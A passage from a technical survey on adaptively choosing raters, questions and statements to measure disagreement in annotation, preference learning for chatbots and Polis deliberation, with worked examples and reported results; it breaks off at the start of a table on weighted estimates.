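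These savings are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers let each run continue, found the round in which the model best matched a separate set of fully rated items, and counted only the ratings collected up to then. A live project would also need a set of fully rated items, and it would have to collect more ratings after its best round to learn that the round had passed.

Representation Diversity was the only rule that made a large difference to the worst-off raters. It cut their distance by 18 per cent compared with random raters, but increased the average distance by 42 per cent. The worst-off raters' distance can fall even if the model has not learned what dissenters think. If 90 per cent of people call a conversation safe and the model predicts a 60–40 split, its prediction is closer to every dissenter's answer than the correct 90–10 split is. The collected ratings suggest that something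 like this happened. Towards the end of the runs, random raters produced about the right level of disagreement for 64 per cent of conversations, while Representation Diversity did so for only 17 per cent, mostly because it overstated the disagreement. Early on, when there were few ratings per conversation, it was slightly more accurate than random choice, at 32 per cent compared with 27.

A project measuring disagreement could therefore use such a rule briefly to look for dissenting views, but should not treat the resulting ratings as a sample of the population. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that seeking out rare answers can make the data too sensitive to noise, because careless raters also give unusual answers.

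Choosing the rater helped much less on the other two datasets, which have only three or four ratings per item. The replay could only use people who had rated the item, and soon ran out of them. On one of these datasets, a set of tweets labelled for moral values, the four rules saved 0.4 to 1.7 per cent of ratings for the value "care" when the items were random. Picking uncertain tweets and collecting all their ratings saved 12.7 per cent. The four rules gave average distances of 0.037 to 0.040, slightly worse than the 0.032 from the full data, and worst-off distances of 0.243 to 0.258, compared with 0.251.

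The third dataset contains social media comments rated for aspects of hate speech. The savings were large for ratings of whether a comment dehumanises people, but they had little to do with the choice of rater. When comments were chosen at random, three of the rules saved 62.5 per cent, choosing raters at random saved 50 per cent, and collecting all the ratings of each comment saved 60.1 per cent. The average distance was about 0.08 for all these options, and the worst-off distance was between 0.478 and 0.489 for the four rules and 0.496 for collecting all the ratings. Choosing uncertain comments instead reduced the four rules' savings to between 3 and 8 per cent.

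### Asking raters to predict other groups

When members of a group are scarce, a project can use vicarious rating, which means asking other people how the group would respond. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news videos. About 20 raters judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. They said how offensive they found it and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it.

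The table shows how well the majority answers matched the ratings of the group in question. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The third column uses the outsiders' own opinions instead of their predictions.

| Group predicted | Outsiders | Outsiders' own opinions | Their predictions | Their predictions, comments on abortion |
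|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 |

Asking outsiders to predict a group's opinions hardly helped. On general comments, predictions raised kappa by at most 0.04 over the outsiders' own opinions, and they lowered it in two of the six cases. On abortion, independents' own opinions matched those of Republicans fairly well (0.36), but their predictions of Republican opinion did not (0.15). On guns, agreement was close to chance for every prediction, between −0.04 and 0.04. With as few as six raters on each side, sampling noise lowers all these figures, but it affects opinions and predictions alike.

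Agreement among predictors does not show that they are accurate. On abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive (kappa of 0.57), but neither group predicted better than chance. An adaptive rule that stopped collecting ratings once predictors agreed would treat these unreliable predictions as settled.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) analysed the same data and found that Republicans agreed more with one another when predicting Democrats' reactions than when giving their own. Independents also agreed more when predicting either party's reactions than when giving their own. The spread of predictions about a group is therefore a poor guide to how much people disagree. Independents predicted Democrats' reactions better than Republicans did, so a project short of Democrats would get better predictions from independents.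 Neither Democrats nor independents predicted Republicans' reactions especially well, which is a reason to collect direct ratings from Republicans first.

A single predicted label also cannot show disagreement within the group. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, instead asked people to predict what percentage of women, or of men, would call a comment toxic. They compared these predictions with direct ratings of 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 women and 50 men. The predictions varied less from person to person than the direct ratings did, but they were biased. People underestimated the percentage for comments that most of the group found toxic and overestimated it for the rest, which makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

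Collecting more predictions does not remove a shared bias. Suppose predictions are off by 15 percentage points on average and the true share is 20 per cent. The squared bias is 0.0225, while the mean of n direct ratings has a variance of 0.16/n, or 0.02 for eight ratings. Eight direct ratings are therefore more accurate on average than any number of predictions. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, predictions were less accurate than the same number of direct ratings at every budget. When a direct rating cost ten times as much as an outsider's prediction, predictions were more accurate only for budgets up to about the price of one direct rating. Asking outsiders about women and men at the same time reduced the bias and made predictions the better choice at somewhat larger budgets.

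The researchers then combined predictions with direct ratings. They estimated each predictor's bias, separately for comments that most of the group found toxic and for the others, and subtracted it from the predictions. They adjusted the result using one to three direct ratings per comment. This method gave the most accurate estimates when budgets were limited and direct ratings cost five or ten times as much as predictions. With larger budgets, direct ratings alone were most accurate.

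Language models can make the same predictions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a rule for choosing annotators should also decide whether to ask a person or a model. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the comments from Duan and colleagues' study and found that one model's estimate of the share of women who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as three to five direct ratings from women. Individual people making such predictions were less accurate than the models. Switching on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would rate the comment.

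The models did worse with the groups that are hardest to recruit. On DICES, one model's prediction error rose steadily as Amin and colleagues defined the group by more traits, and it was generally larger for less common ethnic groups. People were also significantly better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. Predictions can replace a few ratings from a large group, but they are least reliable for small groups, where saving money would help most.

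*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* concentrates human ratings on the groups for which the model's errors are largest. These include minorities that the model represents badly. They also include groups whose members differ widely among themselves, because individual answers in such groups are hard to predict even if the model represents the group adequately.

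## Choosing questions and respondents by expected information

Most of the rules for matching raters to prompts use simple signals, such as which group flagged the most pilot conversations. A more general approach is to predict how much each possible answer would reduce uncertainty about the estimand, and collect the answers expected to reduce it most. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for opinion surveys, where the items are questions and the raters are respondents, and for training chatbots on people's preferences.

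### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the predicted probability of each possible answer, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0.72 bits when they are 80 to 20.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether Ana would approve of a chatbot telling a joke about religion, and yes and no are equally likely. The researcher can ask her one other question.

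| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of approval after yes | Chance of approval after no | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should comedians be free to mock religion? | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Do you tell jokes about religion yourself? | 10% | 100% | 44% | 0.11 bits |
| Do you prefer tea to coffee? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Either answer to the question about comedians would cut the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, so the expected gain is 0.28. A yes to the question about her own jokes would remove all the uncertainty, but Ana will probably say no, which would leave 0.99 bits. Her answer about tea is as hard to predict as her answer about comedians, but it would reveal nothing about the joke. A rule that always chose the question with the most uncertain answer would rank these two equally.

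In general, if Z is what the researcher wants to know, the expected information gain (EIG) of question x is

EIG(x) = H(Z | answers so far) − E[H(Z | answers so far, plus the answer to x)],

where E averages over the possible answers to x.

The same calculation helps choose respondents. If Ben's earlier answers already make it 95 per cent likely that he would say yes about comedians, asking him gains only 0.06 bits, so it is better to ask Ana. Her answer may also improve predictions about people like her, so the score for asking someone a question is the total reduction in uncertainty about everyone. If Ana resembles 50 other people and her answer removes 0.02 bits of uncertainty about each, her score rises to 1.28 bits. Someone who resembles only five others would score 0.38 bits. This score favours respondents from large groups, even when the researcher knows equally little about the small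 ones.

The calculation needs a probability for every possible answer. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) gets these probabilities from a language model. The model was fine-tuned on many people's past answers so that it could predict a new person's answers from the few given so far. It simulates answers to each candidate question, and the researcher uses them to estimate how much the question would sharpen the predictions of Z. The method separates uncertainty that more answers would remove from random variation that would remain however many questions a person answered. If the model's probabilities are right, only the removable uncertainty counts towards the gain.

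### Adaptive group elicitation

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, extended this method from one person to a group. Their procedure, adaptive group elicitation, asks a fraction of the members some questions and uses the answers to predict how every member would answer a few target questions that nobody is asked.

The researchers first train two models on other people's answers. One is a language model fine-tuned to predict a person's next answer from earlier ones. The other is a graph neural network, which represents people, demographic traits and possible answers as points in a network. Links join people to their traits and the answers they gave, and the model learns to predict missing links. The survey then runs in rounds.

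1. Choose a question. For each candidate question, the language model simulates every member's answer and estimates how much it would reduce the entropy of that member's predicted target answers. The procedure adds up the reductions and picks the question with the largest total.
2. Group similar people. The graph network summarises each member's traits and answers as a list of numbers. The procedure sorts members with similar numbers into k clusters, where k is the number of people it can afford to ask.
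3. Ask the person at the centre of each cluster.
4. Fill in the other answers. The graph network predicts how everyone else would have answered, and the procedure adds these predictions to their records as if they were real answers.
5. Return to the first step with the remaining questions.

The method here uses expected information gain only to choose the question, and calculates it as if everyone would answer. It chooses respondents by similarity alone. Ding and colleagues prove that a procedure that always picked the most informative combination of question and respondents would gather at least 43 per cent as much information as the best possible plan. The proof assumes, among other things, that each new answer adds less information as answers accumulate.

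Their guarantee for choosing the question first and then the respondents is weaker. It also requires assuming that no question is informative about only a small subset of people, such as one that divides a religious minority and nobody else. The proof also assumes that the chosen respondents are the most informative, but the procedure uses cluster centres instead.

### Results on three opinion datasets

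Ding and colleagues replayed answers from three US datasets. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES) supplied 30 support-or-oppose policy questions. OpinionQA supplied 30 Pew Research Center survey questions with three to five possible answers, and Twin-2K supplied 40 questions, mostly about economic preferences and decision-making. The team trained the models on respondents from the South and tested them on respondents from the West. Each trial had 20 candidate questions and five target questions, and the procedure put one question per round to 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the respondents.

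All three baselines predicted answers with a fine-tuned language model. One picked questions at random and another by expected information gain. The third also used the model to fill in missing answers, treating each person separately. With a 10 per cent budget on the CES, adaptive group elicitation was 17.1 per cent more accurate than the best baseline in the first round and 12.6 per cent more accurate by the fourth. These gains are relative, so a 12.6 per cent gain over a baseline that was right 65 per cent of the time would add about eight percentage points. The method also beat the baselines on the other datasets and with larger budgets.

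The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Choosing questions by expected information gain was consistently better than choosing at random, and the advantage grew over the rounds. Filling in answers with the graph network helped considerably more. When the language model filled in the answers instead, accuracy did not reliably improve, and with small budgets its probabilities often became less reliable over the rounds. Simulating several rounds ahead before choosing a question barely changed overall accuracy.

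The table compares cluster centres with randomly chosen respondents after four rounds. The "hardest 5 per cent" are the respondents for whom predictions improve most when the model uses their real answers instead of filled-in ones.

| Respondents asked | CES, everyone | CES, hardest 5% | OpinionQA, everyone | OpinionQA, hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 16.8% |
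| 30%, random | 78.4% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 37.7% |
| 30%, cluster centres | 79.0% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 41.5% |
| 50%, random | 79.3% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| 50%, cluster centres | 80.1% | 82.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Everybody | 80.6% | 90.9% | 50.7% | 72.0% |

On the CES, predictions made without asking anybody were right 76 per cent of the time, and asking everybody added less than five percentage points. Choosing respondents by cluster instead of at random added less than one point overall. For the hardest 5 per cent, choosing by cluster added 7 points with the smaller budget and nearly 11 with the larger one.

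Without these people's own answers, the model predicted their views on yes-or-no questions less accurately than a coin toss would. This is partly because the group was defined as people for whom the filled-in answers failed. The comparison between clusters and random choice is fairer because both apply to the same people.

The size of the clusters may explain why the larger budget helped these people more. With a 50 per cent budget, clusters contain two people on average, so someone with an unusual combination of traits will often be asked. With a 10 per cent budget, they contain ten. In the experiment on planning ahead, the standard procedure's accuracy for the hardest 5 per cent was 32 per cent with the smaller budget and 56 per cent with the larger one. Traits also limit what the clusters can capture, because the graph network can't distinguish two people with the same recorded traits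 until one of them answers. The filled-in answers therefore can't reveal a disagreement between them.

### Predicting individuals and estimating shares

Ding and colleagues scored their method on how well it predicted individuals' answers, which is a different task from estimating the distribution of disagreement. Suppose 80 per cent of a group supports a policy. A model that predicts "support" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, but its predictions show no disagreement. A model that predicts "support" for a random 80 per cent of people and "oppose" for the rest gets the distribution right, but on average it is right for only 68 per cent of individuals.

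Probabilities can serve both purposes. If a model gives each person an 80 per cent chance of supporting the policy, the average of its predictions is the correct share. Adaptive group elicitation also did better than the baselines on two measures that reward accurate probabilities, so its predictions might produce good estimates of shares. But a study of disagreement would need to test those estimates directly against estimates from a random sample. A random sample of 100 people estimates an 80 per cent share with a standard error of 4 percentage points and needs no model. The procedure picks cluster centres by a fixed rule, not at random, so they have no selection probabilities to use in inverse probability weighting.

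*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) presents a system that estimates what proportion of a population would choose each of several options. Each question shows only some of the options, since people may skip a long list. The system scores each question by multiplying its expected information gain by the estimated chance that people will answer a question of that length. In a simulation with seven options and 100 questions, the squared error was 0.0130 for random questions and about 0.0118 for this rule. Expected information gain alone did worse than random choice, at 0.0152, because it does not account for the risk that people will not answer.

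The system pools everyone into one population and assumes that the relative popularity of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. That assumption can fail badly when groups disagree. Suppose half of the population chooses A, B and C in the proportions 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and the other half in the proportions 0, 20 and 80. Overall, 14.5 per cent choose B and 40.5 per cent choose C, so the model predicts that B would win 26 per cent of the votes in a choice between B and C. But B would actually win 55 per cent, because nearly all supporters of A prefer B to C. Questions that list only a few options would therefore distort the system's estimates for a divided population.

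### Whose uncertainty counts

Summing information over people also does not show who benefits from it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Who Should We Listen to More?* In their setting, a language model predicts which of two chatbot replies each person would prefer, and a limited number of human answers replace some of the predictions. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each pair of person and prompt a score with three factors: the error that a human answer is expected to remove, a weight for the person, and a priority for people poorly represented by the current labels.

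The error estimate comes from comparing the model with three others. If the model gives a probability p̂ that a person prefers a reply and the others give μ on average, the expected squared error is

μ(1 − p̂)² + (1 − μ)p̂².

A prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the other models predict. A confident prediction of 0.9 scores 0.09 if the other models' predictions average 0.9, but 0.41 if they average 0.5. WAPA can therefore find predictions that are confident but probably wrong, which a rule based on the model's own entropy would miss.

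The researchers tested WAPA on four collections of invented people with synthetic preferences, using human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. They measured label quality as 100 per cent minus the average squared error. Compared with random choice, the entropy rule raised average quality by 1.1 to 1.2 points, but raised quality for the worst-served tenth of people by at most 0.6. WAPA raised the average by 4.7 to 4.9 points and the worst-served tenth by 4.8 to 5.7. Synthetic preferences may be easier for the comparison models to predict than real ones, so the gains could be smaller with real people.

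Ding and colleagues also prove that maximising average quality can leave one group below an acceptable standard even when the budget is large enough for every group to meet it. This can happen if each answer from another group removes slightly more error, because the rule then assigns the whole budget to that other group. Suitable group weights can correct the problem. In the experiments, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people gave them more than a third of the human labels and raised their label quality by 9 to 10 points. It also lowered average quality and the quality for the worst-served tenth, so choosing the weights means deciding whose views matter most to the project.

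### D-optimal design

Developers usually train a chatbot on preferences by fitting a reward model, which gives higher scores to replies people prefer, and then training the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Fitting the reward model requires estimating many weights at once. D-optimal design is a way to choose comparisons that improve all of these estimates together.

Suppose a simple reward model has one weight for accuracy and one for politeness. The answers so far provide 100 units of Fisher information about accuracy and 4 about politeness, which gives standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. One new comparison would add 10 units about accuracy, and another would add 1 about politeness. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for the weights. In this example, the determinant is the product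 of the two amounts. The accuracy comparison would raise it from 400 to 440 and the politeness comparison would raise it to 500, so D-optimal design favours the politeness comparison.

Some versions of the design use only the features of the replies, not the answers people have given. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), such a version predicted preferences well early on but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling, which uses the answers, started more slowly but eventually did about as well as the study's own method, which combines the two criteria.

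### Dual active learning

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used D-optimal design to pick conversations and human raters together. They call the raters teachers. In their model, a teacher prefers one reply to another with probability

P = 1/[1 + exp(−β θᵀz)],

where z is the difference between the replies' features, θ contains the reward model's weights, and β is the teacher's "rationality" on that topic. The algorithm scores every pair of conversation and teacher by

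β²P(1 − P) × zᵀH⁻¹z,

where H is the information collected so far. The last factor is large when the replies differ in ways about which earlier comparisons revealed little. The algorithm asks the pair with the highest score, updates θ and repeats.

A less rational teacher can be more informative when one reply is much better than the other. Suppose the difference is 2 units of reward. A teacher with β = 2 will choose the better reply 98 per cent of the time, and the information from the answer, β²P(1 − P), is 0.07. A teacher with β = 1 will choose it 88 per cent of the time, and the information is 0.10. The more rational teacher's answer is almost certain in advance, while the other's occasional mistakes help to show how large the difference is. When the difference is only half a unit, the more rational teacher is over three times as informative.

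In a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, the error in the estimated weights was 3.30 with random choice, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the conversations, and 1.25 when it chose both. The simulated teachers followed the model exactly.

A test on PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of chatbot replies, gave smaller gains. Liu and colleagues sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then used each trained reward model to pick the best of two to four replies. With dual active learning, the chosen replies had an average human score of 69.7 or 69.8, depending on the batch size, compared with 68.7 and 69.3 for random choice. Using the method to choose only the conversations gave 68.4 at both batch sizes, slightly worse than random, although this had been the more useful half of the method in the simulation.

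### When raters value different things

Dual active learning builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It lets teachers differ in how reliably they follow a reward but assumes they all share the same reward parameter θ, so a teacher with different values can appear only as an unreliable one.

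Suppose that in every comparison on some topic the shared reward is 1 unit higher for one reply than for the other. A teacher who prefers the higher-reward reply 80 per cent of the time gets a β of 1.39, and one who prefers it 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. For the same conversation, an answer from the first teacher scores nearly eight times as high. The second teacher may be careless, or may hold firm and consistent views that differ from the majority's in 40 per cent of the comparisons, and the model does not distinguish between these cases. If a teacher disagrees with the shared reward more often than not, the best-fitting β is 0, the lowest value allowed. The score is then zero for every conversation on that topic, so nothing in the algorithm favours asking that teacher about it. AdaCrowd, the image-labelling method, has a similar weakness.

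The PRISM test could not detect this problem, because it pooled everyone's scores. A reward model that learned mostly from the majority could still pick replies with a high average score.

Real disagreement may also reduce the benefit of active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several methods for learning rewards in simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels from one consistent source. With real labels from many annotators, no active method did better than the version of it that chose comparisons at random. The test does not show whether different values or ordinary mistakes were responsible, and all the methods fitted the real labels poorly.

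Giving each rater group its own θ would let the model treat consistent dissent as information about that group. But the reward model in the PRISM test had 3,072 weights, so separate rewards for 14 groups would have 43,008, and the experiment was limited to 5,000 comparisons. A practical version would need partial pooling, as item response models with many groups do.

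## Choosing the statements that participants see in online deliberation

Participants in online deliberation write the items themselves during the discussion, whereas researchers usually write the items for surveys and preference studies in advance. On Polis, an open-source platform that governments, journalists and activists have used, organisers start the discussion with a short prompt. Participants respond with brief statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. The votes form a table like the one for raters and prompts, but most of its cells stay empty.

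In a Taiwanese discussion about regulating Uber, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 submitted statements, or about 5 per cent (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*). The discussion took place on Polis in 2015, before the platform had a rule for prioritising statements. At the time, the platform's developers generally advised moderators to limit the number of statements to avoid wasting participants' time, as they report in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). They later added a prioritisation rule, which they call comment routing.

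### How Polis picks the next statement

Polis gives each statement a priority:

Priority = [P_agree × (1 − P_pass) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

N is the number of votes on the statement so far. P_agree and P_pass are the shares of "agree" and "pass" votes, with 1 added to each count and 2 to the total, so that both start at one half. E is the statement's extremity. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and E is large if a vote on the statement moves a person far from the centre. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, since it is 9 before anyone has voted, 3 after ten votes and 1.5 after twenty. Polis picks the next statement at random from those the participant has not yet voted on, with probabilities proportional to priority.

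Suppose two statements have the same extremity and 50 votes each, including five passes. If 40 people agreed with one and 10 with the other, the popular statement has about 14 times the priority of the other. A new statement with the same extremity has about ten times the priority of the popular one, but most of its bonus for being new disappears within 20 votes. After that, a statement that only a minority supports will rarely appear unless its extremity is unusually high.

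The formula serves several aims, including finding agreement and placing people on the map, but not estimating how many people hold each view. It also does not depend on who is voting, so Polis does not target a statement at the people most likely to disagree with it.

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains in *Comment Routing* that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear or irrelevant. It adds that people may also pass on expert statements because the language is technical, in which case participants would rarely see them under the rule. Small and colleagues call the routing "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". For instance, the bonus for new statements fades at the same rate however many statements a discussion has, although they think the rate should probably depend on that number.

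### Summarising a mostly empty table

Polis can list the statements with the most support among the people who saw them. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list can leave out the views of nearly half the participants. If 51 per cent agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, only the first set will appear.

Polis therefore also measures agreement between groups. It fills each gap in the table with the statement's average vote, drops participants with fewer than seven votes, and sorts the rest into two to five opinion groups. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 10 per cent in another scores 0.09, while one with 50 per cent in both scores 0.25. This identifies common ground but leaves out statements that matter to only one group. Polis lists each group's most distinctive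 statements separately, but the result is not guaranteed to represent everyone.

The groups may also be unreliable when there are few votes. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Structure of Bridging*, using complete votes about the candidates in two French presidential elections. They hid some of the votes and compared the resulting ranking by group agreement with the ranking from the full data. When they hid votes at random, the ranking became noticeably worse once fewer than half remained. When they simulated Polis's routing and kept only a small share of the votes, the two rankings were negatively correlated. Two alternative measures, which average over many ways of dividing the voters, remained stable.

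The median Polis dataset in the collection that Blair and colleagues used contains only 15.5 per cent of the possible votes, so the problem could be common. But their test probably exaggerates it, because the elections had only 12 and 16 candidates. Someone who votes on 15 per cent of 16 candidates casts two or three votes, well below Polis's minimum of seven. In a discussion with 100 statements, the same percentage would be 15 votes.

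### Justified representation

Halpern and colleagues treat the summary as an election in which n participants choose k statements. They want the result to satisfy justified representation, which requires that whenever at least n/k participants all agree with the same statement, at least one of them agrees with a selected statement. For example, if 1,000 participants choose ten statements and 100 of them agree with the same statement, at least one of those 100 must agree with one of the ten selected.

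The requirement is modest, since only one member of the group has to agree with a selected statement. A stronger version, extended justified representation, requires more for larger groups. If a group is three times the minimum size and its members all agree with the same three statements, at least one member must agree with three of the selected statements. In the 51–49 example, a list of the five most popular statements fails even the basic requirement, because 49 per cent of participants agree with none of them and a group needs only 20 per cent of participants to qualify.

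### Why a fixed design can miss the statement half the voters need

To see how much information meeting the requirement takes, suppose a single query reveals how the whole population would vote on a small set of statements, including which people agree with several of them. A non-adaptive design has to choose all of these sets before making any queries.

Halpern and colleagues give an example with two places to fill. Three statements are hidden among many others that nobody supports, and each query covers two statements.

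| Participants | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Second half | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

The selection must include statement 1, or the first half of the participants will have no statement they agree with. But all three statements have 50 per cent support, so the totals don't show which one to include. The only way to distinguish them is to put two of them in the same query and see whether the same people agree with both.

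With 197 statements there are 19,306 possible pairs. A fixed design that covers 1,072 of them, or about one in eighteen, has at most a one-in-six chance of including any of the three useful pairs. If it includes none of them, it can only pick two of the three statements at random, which leaves out statement 1 a third of the time. The design therefore fails in more than a quarter of cases.

An adaptive design needs at most 100 queries. It first covers all 197 statements with 99 pairs, which identifies the three with support, and then queries two of those three together. If the same people agree with both, the third must be statement 1, and the design selects it along with either of the others. If different people agree with them, those two statements already represent everyone.

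The example alone would not rule out a fixed design in practice, because a query about 20 statements covers 190 pairs, and little more than 100 well-chosen sets might cover every pair. But Halpern and colleagues construct a harder case with six places, where seven statements look identical even in pairs, so the design needs the right sets of three. They also found patterns by computer search that require at least on the order of m¹¹ queries, where m is the number of statements.

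The table compares this with their adaptive algorithm. It leaves out constant factors and treats the number of statements per query as fixed. The last row is for a weaker guarantee, which covers only groups larger than the usual minimum by some fixed proportion.

| Design | A query reveals everyone's votes | A query reaches one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, worst case | At least m¹¹ | At least m¹¹ |
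| Adaptive | mk² log k | mk⁶ log k log m |
| Adaptive, weaker guarantee | mk log k | mk³ log k log m |

If the number of statements doubles, the worst-case requirement for a fixed design grows 2,048-fold, while the adaptive requirement in the first column only doubles. The m¹¹ result matters less for ordinary discussions than its size suggests, because the construction needs at least 72 places, and with exactly 72 it shows only that a fixed design below that requirement must fail about once in 73 attempts. The quadratic growth in the three-statement example is more relevant, since it applies to selections of two or more statements. Failure can also be made much more likely in that example. If the second half of the participants agreed with 19 statements instead of two, a random choice of two from the 20 would include the essential one only a tenth of the time.

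Fixed designs keep one advantage, which is that no participant can influence what others see.

### An adaptive search for representative statements

The adaptive algorithm uses a score called proportional approval voting. Each participant contributes 1 point for the first selected statement they agree with, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The score is the average of the participants' totals. A statement therefore adds more to the score when its supporters agree with few of the other selected statements.

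1. Start with any k statements.
2. Ask participants to vote on all k of them and on some challengers from outside the selection.
3. Estimate how much each challenger would add to the score.
4. If the best challenger would add at least 1/k, put it in and remove the statement whose loss lowers the score least. Then return to the second step.
5. Otherwise, stop.

The stopping rule guarantees justified representation. If n/k participants agreed with an unselected statement and with none of the selected ones, adding that statement would give each of them a full point and raise the average by at least 1/k, so the search would not have stopped.

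In the 51–49 example with five places, suppose the search starts with five statements from the larger camp. A statement from the smaller camp would add 0.49, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the search swaps one in. A second would add 0.245, so the search swaps that in too. A third would add only 0.16, so the search stops with three statements from the larger camp and two from the smaller.

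In a real discussion each query reaches one person, so the algorithm has to estimate the gains from samples. Its guarantee is then proven only for numbers of participants far beyond any real project. For 197 statements, five places, 20 votes per participant and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives more than four billion participants, or about 13 million if the guarantee covers only groups twice the normal minimum size. These are worst-case upper limits, and actual discussions may need far fewer people.

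Halpern and colleagues also developed a version that makes better use of votes. The basic algorithm discards all earlier votes after each swap and shows every challenger equally often. The improved version reuses old votes, shows promising statements more often, and makes a swap as soon as the votes give enough confidence that it is an improvement. Like the upper-confidence-bound rules for rater groups, it uses optimistic estimates for uncertain statements. Its proven worst case is slightly worse than the basic algorithm's, so the argument for using it depends on experiments.

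### Tests on Polis and Reddit

The researchers replayed 13 Polis discussions, with 87 to 1,000 participants and 31 to 1,719 statements. Each participant voted on 20 statements, and the algorithms selected 5, 7 or 10. Most votes were missing from the original data, so the researchers first filled them in with a model that predicts votes from patterns in the recorded ones. They also removed statements with more than 60 per cent support, because these would have made representation too easy.

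Each selection's score was 1 divided by the product of k and the most that any further statement could add. A score of 1 or more ensures extended justified representation, but a selection with a lower score may still provide it. The improved algorithm scored at least 1 in 83 per cent of cases and never below 0.75. The basic version often scored below 1 with so few participants. Choosing the most popular statements gave a score below 1 in 38 per cent of cases, even with access to every vote.

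For the Reddit test, the team combined votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When they selected the ten most popular comments, about a quarter of voters agreed with at most one, while about 60 per cent agreed with seven or more. When a search with access to all the votes selected the comments, less than 10 per cent of voters agreed with at most one and about 40 per cent agreed with seven or more. The improved algorithm gave a similar distribution, although it used each person's votes on less than 1 per cent of the comments.

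These results suggest that the method can work with a few hundred people, but they do not show how many votes adaptivity saves, because the experiments did not include a comparison with a fixed design using the same number of votes. The filled-in votes may follow group patterns more closely than real votes do, which would make groups easier to represent. The algorithms also did not use the sample sizes from the proofs. For example, the basic version showed each challenger to only six people before making a decision.

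Live discussions would add further difficulties. Participants have to vote on the whole current selection before they can judge any challengers. At the Taiwanese average of 10.57 votes per participant, a selection of ten statements would leave almost no votes for new ones. Late statements may also get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions.

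### Which minorities can claim a place

The proofs and tests show that adaptivity can make minority representation practical when representation is the objective. The search targets people whom the selected statements do not yet represent, because representing them raises the selection's score the most. Adaptive rules with other objectives can stop querying these people.

The guarantee only covers groups that are large and cohesive enough. With ten places, it does not cover a group of 8 per cent of participants, however strongly they agree with one another. It also does not cover 30 per cent who are dissatisfied for different reasons, if no statement has the support of a tenth of all participants. Adding places lowers the minimum group size, but everyone then has to vote on more statements.

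A representative selection is also a poor estimate of the disagreement distribution. In the example with five places, camps of 51 and 49 per cent produce the same three-to-two selection as camps of 60 and 40. The score counts only agreement, so a participant who rejects a statement affects the score in the same way as one who passes. Statements that look unpromising may get very few votes. If 30 per cent of people agree with a statement and six people vote on it, the estimated share who agree has a standard error of 19 percentage points.

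## Estimates from unequally sampled ratings and model predictions

When a rule samples some groups at a higher rate than others, the plain average of the ratings is no longer a fair estimate of opinion. Suppose the two groups from the 200-rating example could supply a pool of 1,000 ratings. Group A would supply 900, including 90 flags, and group B would supply 100, including 50 flags, so the true flag rate is 14 per cent. The project can't afford the full pool, so it collects each of group A's ratings with probability 0.1 and each of group B's with probability 0.5. The table shows a typical result.

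| Group | Possible ratings | Selection probability | Ratings collected | Flags collected | Weight of each flag | Weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
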